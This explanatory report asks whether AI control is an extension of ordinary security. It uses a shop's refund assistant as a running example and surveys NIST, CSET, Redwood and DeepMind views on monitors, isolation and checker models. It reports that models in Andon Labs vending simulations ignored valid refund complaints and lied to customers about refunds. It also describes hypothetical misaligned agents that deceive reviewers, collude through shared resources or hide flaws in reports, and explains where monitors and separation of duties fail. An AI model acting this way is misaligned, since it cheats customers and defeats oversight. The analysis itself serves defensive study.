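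A model's own caution also offers limited protection if the model is misaligned. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants, and reports that Claude does so on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest. This should prevent some honest mistakes, but a misaligned model might be sure what the user wants and do something else without asking.

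The ceiling still doesn't stop the assistant from wrongly refusing refunds, and a misaligned assistant might refuse many. Simulations by Andon Labs, in which models run a vending-machine business for a year, provide some evidence of this. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "lying to customers about refunds".

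TechRepublic cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would do the same in a live business. The behaviour may have been merely overzealous rather than misaligned, since the models were supposed to make money, but the distinction would make no difference to the customers.

If 20 customers a day deserve refunds averaging $40 and the assistant refuses half of them, they lose $400 a day, or $12,000 over 30 days. The shop would need to give customers a way to reach a human and have staff review a random sample of refusals. Ordinary code could also approve the clearest cases, such as a parcel the courier has recorded as lost.

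### Why similar measures don't imply the same threat model

Least privilege, isolation, records and human approval are standard safeguards in both application development and AI control research. CSET illustrates least privilege with an agent that can propose changes to a company's code but can't make them permanent without human review. The rule alone doesn't show whether a developer adopted it because a stranger's comment could steer the agent, because the agent writes buggy code, or because it might sabotage the code on purpose.

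So the approval steps that Dai and colleagues found in most popular agents show that developers limit agents, but not that developers suspect them.

The reason for each measure affects how a developer should set it up. If the concern is that a stranger's text could steer the model, it makes sense to reduce the model's privileges whenever it reads such text. But a misaligned model could misuse its privileges at any time, including while it reads a memo from the shop's owner.

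The assistant's explanation of a refund helps reviewers investigate an honest mistake. If the assistant might be lying, reviewers need to see the customer's original email instead of the assistant's summary.

Isolation may need to be stricter too. A developer who worries about outsiders mainly has to keep a manipulated agent away from secrets and the open internet. If the agents themselves might cooperate against the company, the developer also has to consider any resource that two of them can write to, such as the shared package service in OpenAI's incident.

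### What an application developer can't see

An application developer who wanted to investigate a model's aims would usually lack four things that its maker has or could get.

First, researchers with access to a model's weights can look for signs of deception in its internal activity. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) likens this to a brain scan. A developer who downloads an open model also has the weights, but seldom has the staff to do this analysis.

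Knowing the model's training history would also help the shop. If the shop knew that training had rewarded the model for high customer ratings, it would know to look for overly generous refunds. If training had rewarded profit, it would look for refusals to give refunds.

Full records of the model's reasoning would also help, even if they are not always faithful.

The fourth is an independent model to check the first. This is the easiest to get, because the shop can rent one from another company. Suppose each model misses 10% of bad refunds. If their misses are independent, only 1% will get past both, but if they miss the same refunds, 10% still will. The shop can't easily find out which is true, and it knows no more about the second model's aims than about the first's. The arrangement also fails if one agent can influence another that approves its requests, a danger that *Separation of Duties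 for Privileged LLM Agents* mentions.

NIST evidently thought that developers might need more from model makers, because it asked what documentation or data from them would help people who build agents on their models. CSET believes that advanced forms of control need more work before organisations other than AI companies can use them. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the App Association, a trade group, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small developers.

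The shop is better placed than the model's maker to find out whether a refund was right, because it has the order, the courier's record and sometimes the kettle itself. Anthropic acknowledges that a model often can't see the context that determines whether an action matters; the model's maker usually can't see it either.

### Is control an extension of security, or a different problem?

There is a strong case that control extends ordinary security. Shlegeris (2025), who runs Redwood Research, where the term "AI control" originated, writes in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* that protection against insiders is the branch of computer security closest to control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains the failures in OpenAI's tests using principles much older than language models, such as checking every route by which a program can act. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues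 (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among those who wrote to NIST that the established principles still apply but need adapting.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government extend its existing insider-risk programmes to models. Most of these programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover a model with access to classified files. The memo recommends testing each model under the conditions in which it will be used, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls for whatever testing and monitoring miss. It calls the risks from models and from staff "functionally indistinguishable". That is a fair description of the damage, since a leaked file can do the same harm whoever sent it. It is less convincing about prevention, because fear of dismissal or prison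 can deter an employee.

*Comparing risk from internally deployed AI* makes the opposing case by distinguishing security against outsiders from security against insiders. A website can protect itself from millions of users with fixed, automatic rules, because each user needs very little access. Its engineers need much more access, but they are few enough for colleagues to review their work. Agents inside an AI company may need as much access as engineers and be as numerous as users, so neither approach is enough.

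Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind partly agrees with both views. He told Kahn that "We borrow a lot from security" but that "AI is systematically different from humans". Four Flynn, the company's head of security, gave permissions as an example. Companies usually base them on a person's job, but one agent may do parts of several jobs, so its permissions may have to change with each task.

A further difference is that a misaligned model can do harm through work it has permission to do, such as writing a report that hides a flaw in its evidence. A program that checks actions against a policy would allow the report. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explicitly excludes deceptive behaviour within the model from its scope.

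The more useful view depends on how much access the agent needs. The shop's assistant has three tools and a narrow job, so fixed rules can prevent most of the damage it might do, and reviewing a sample of refusals would reveal much of the rest. A coding agent that can change most of a company's software is closer to the insider in *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI*, and its developer can't write a rule for every harmful change.

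The two views also imply different responsibilities for the model's maker. If control is an extension of security, most of the work belongs to whoever deploys the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of least privilege roughly this way. Deployers set the agent's scope and decide which actions need fresh authorisation, while cloud platforms provide isolated environments. The model's maker has to enforce isolation only in its own products.

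Anthropic's reply to NIST divides the work similarly, with makers improving models' resistance to attacks and deployers handling sandboxing, access, monitoring and logs. This division suits a company that sells models, because it leaves customers to limit the damage when a model fails. But only the shop can cap the refunds its tool issues. On this view, the maker owes the shop accurate documentation, a model that is hard for attackers to steer, and notice before the model changes.

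If a misaligned model is a different problem, the model's maker also has to look for unintended aims, because only the maker has the weights, the training history and the complete reasoning records. It then has to tell its customers what it found. NIST also asked which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities, so makers may have to share some findings privately. A tendency to withhold refunds is probably safe to publish, and a shop that knew about it could start by checking the assistant's refusals.
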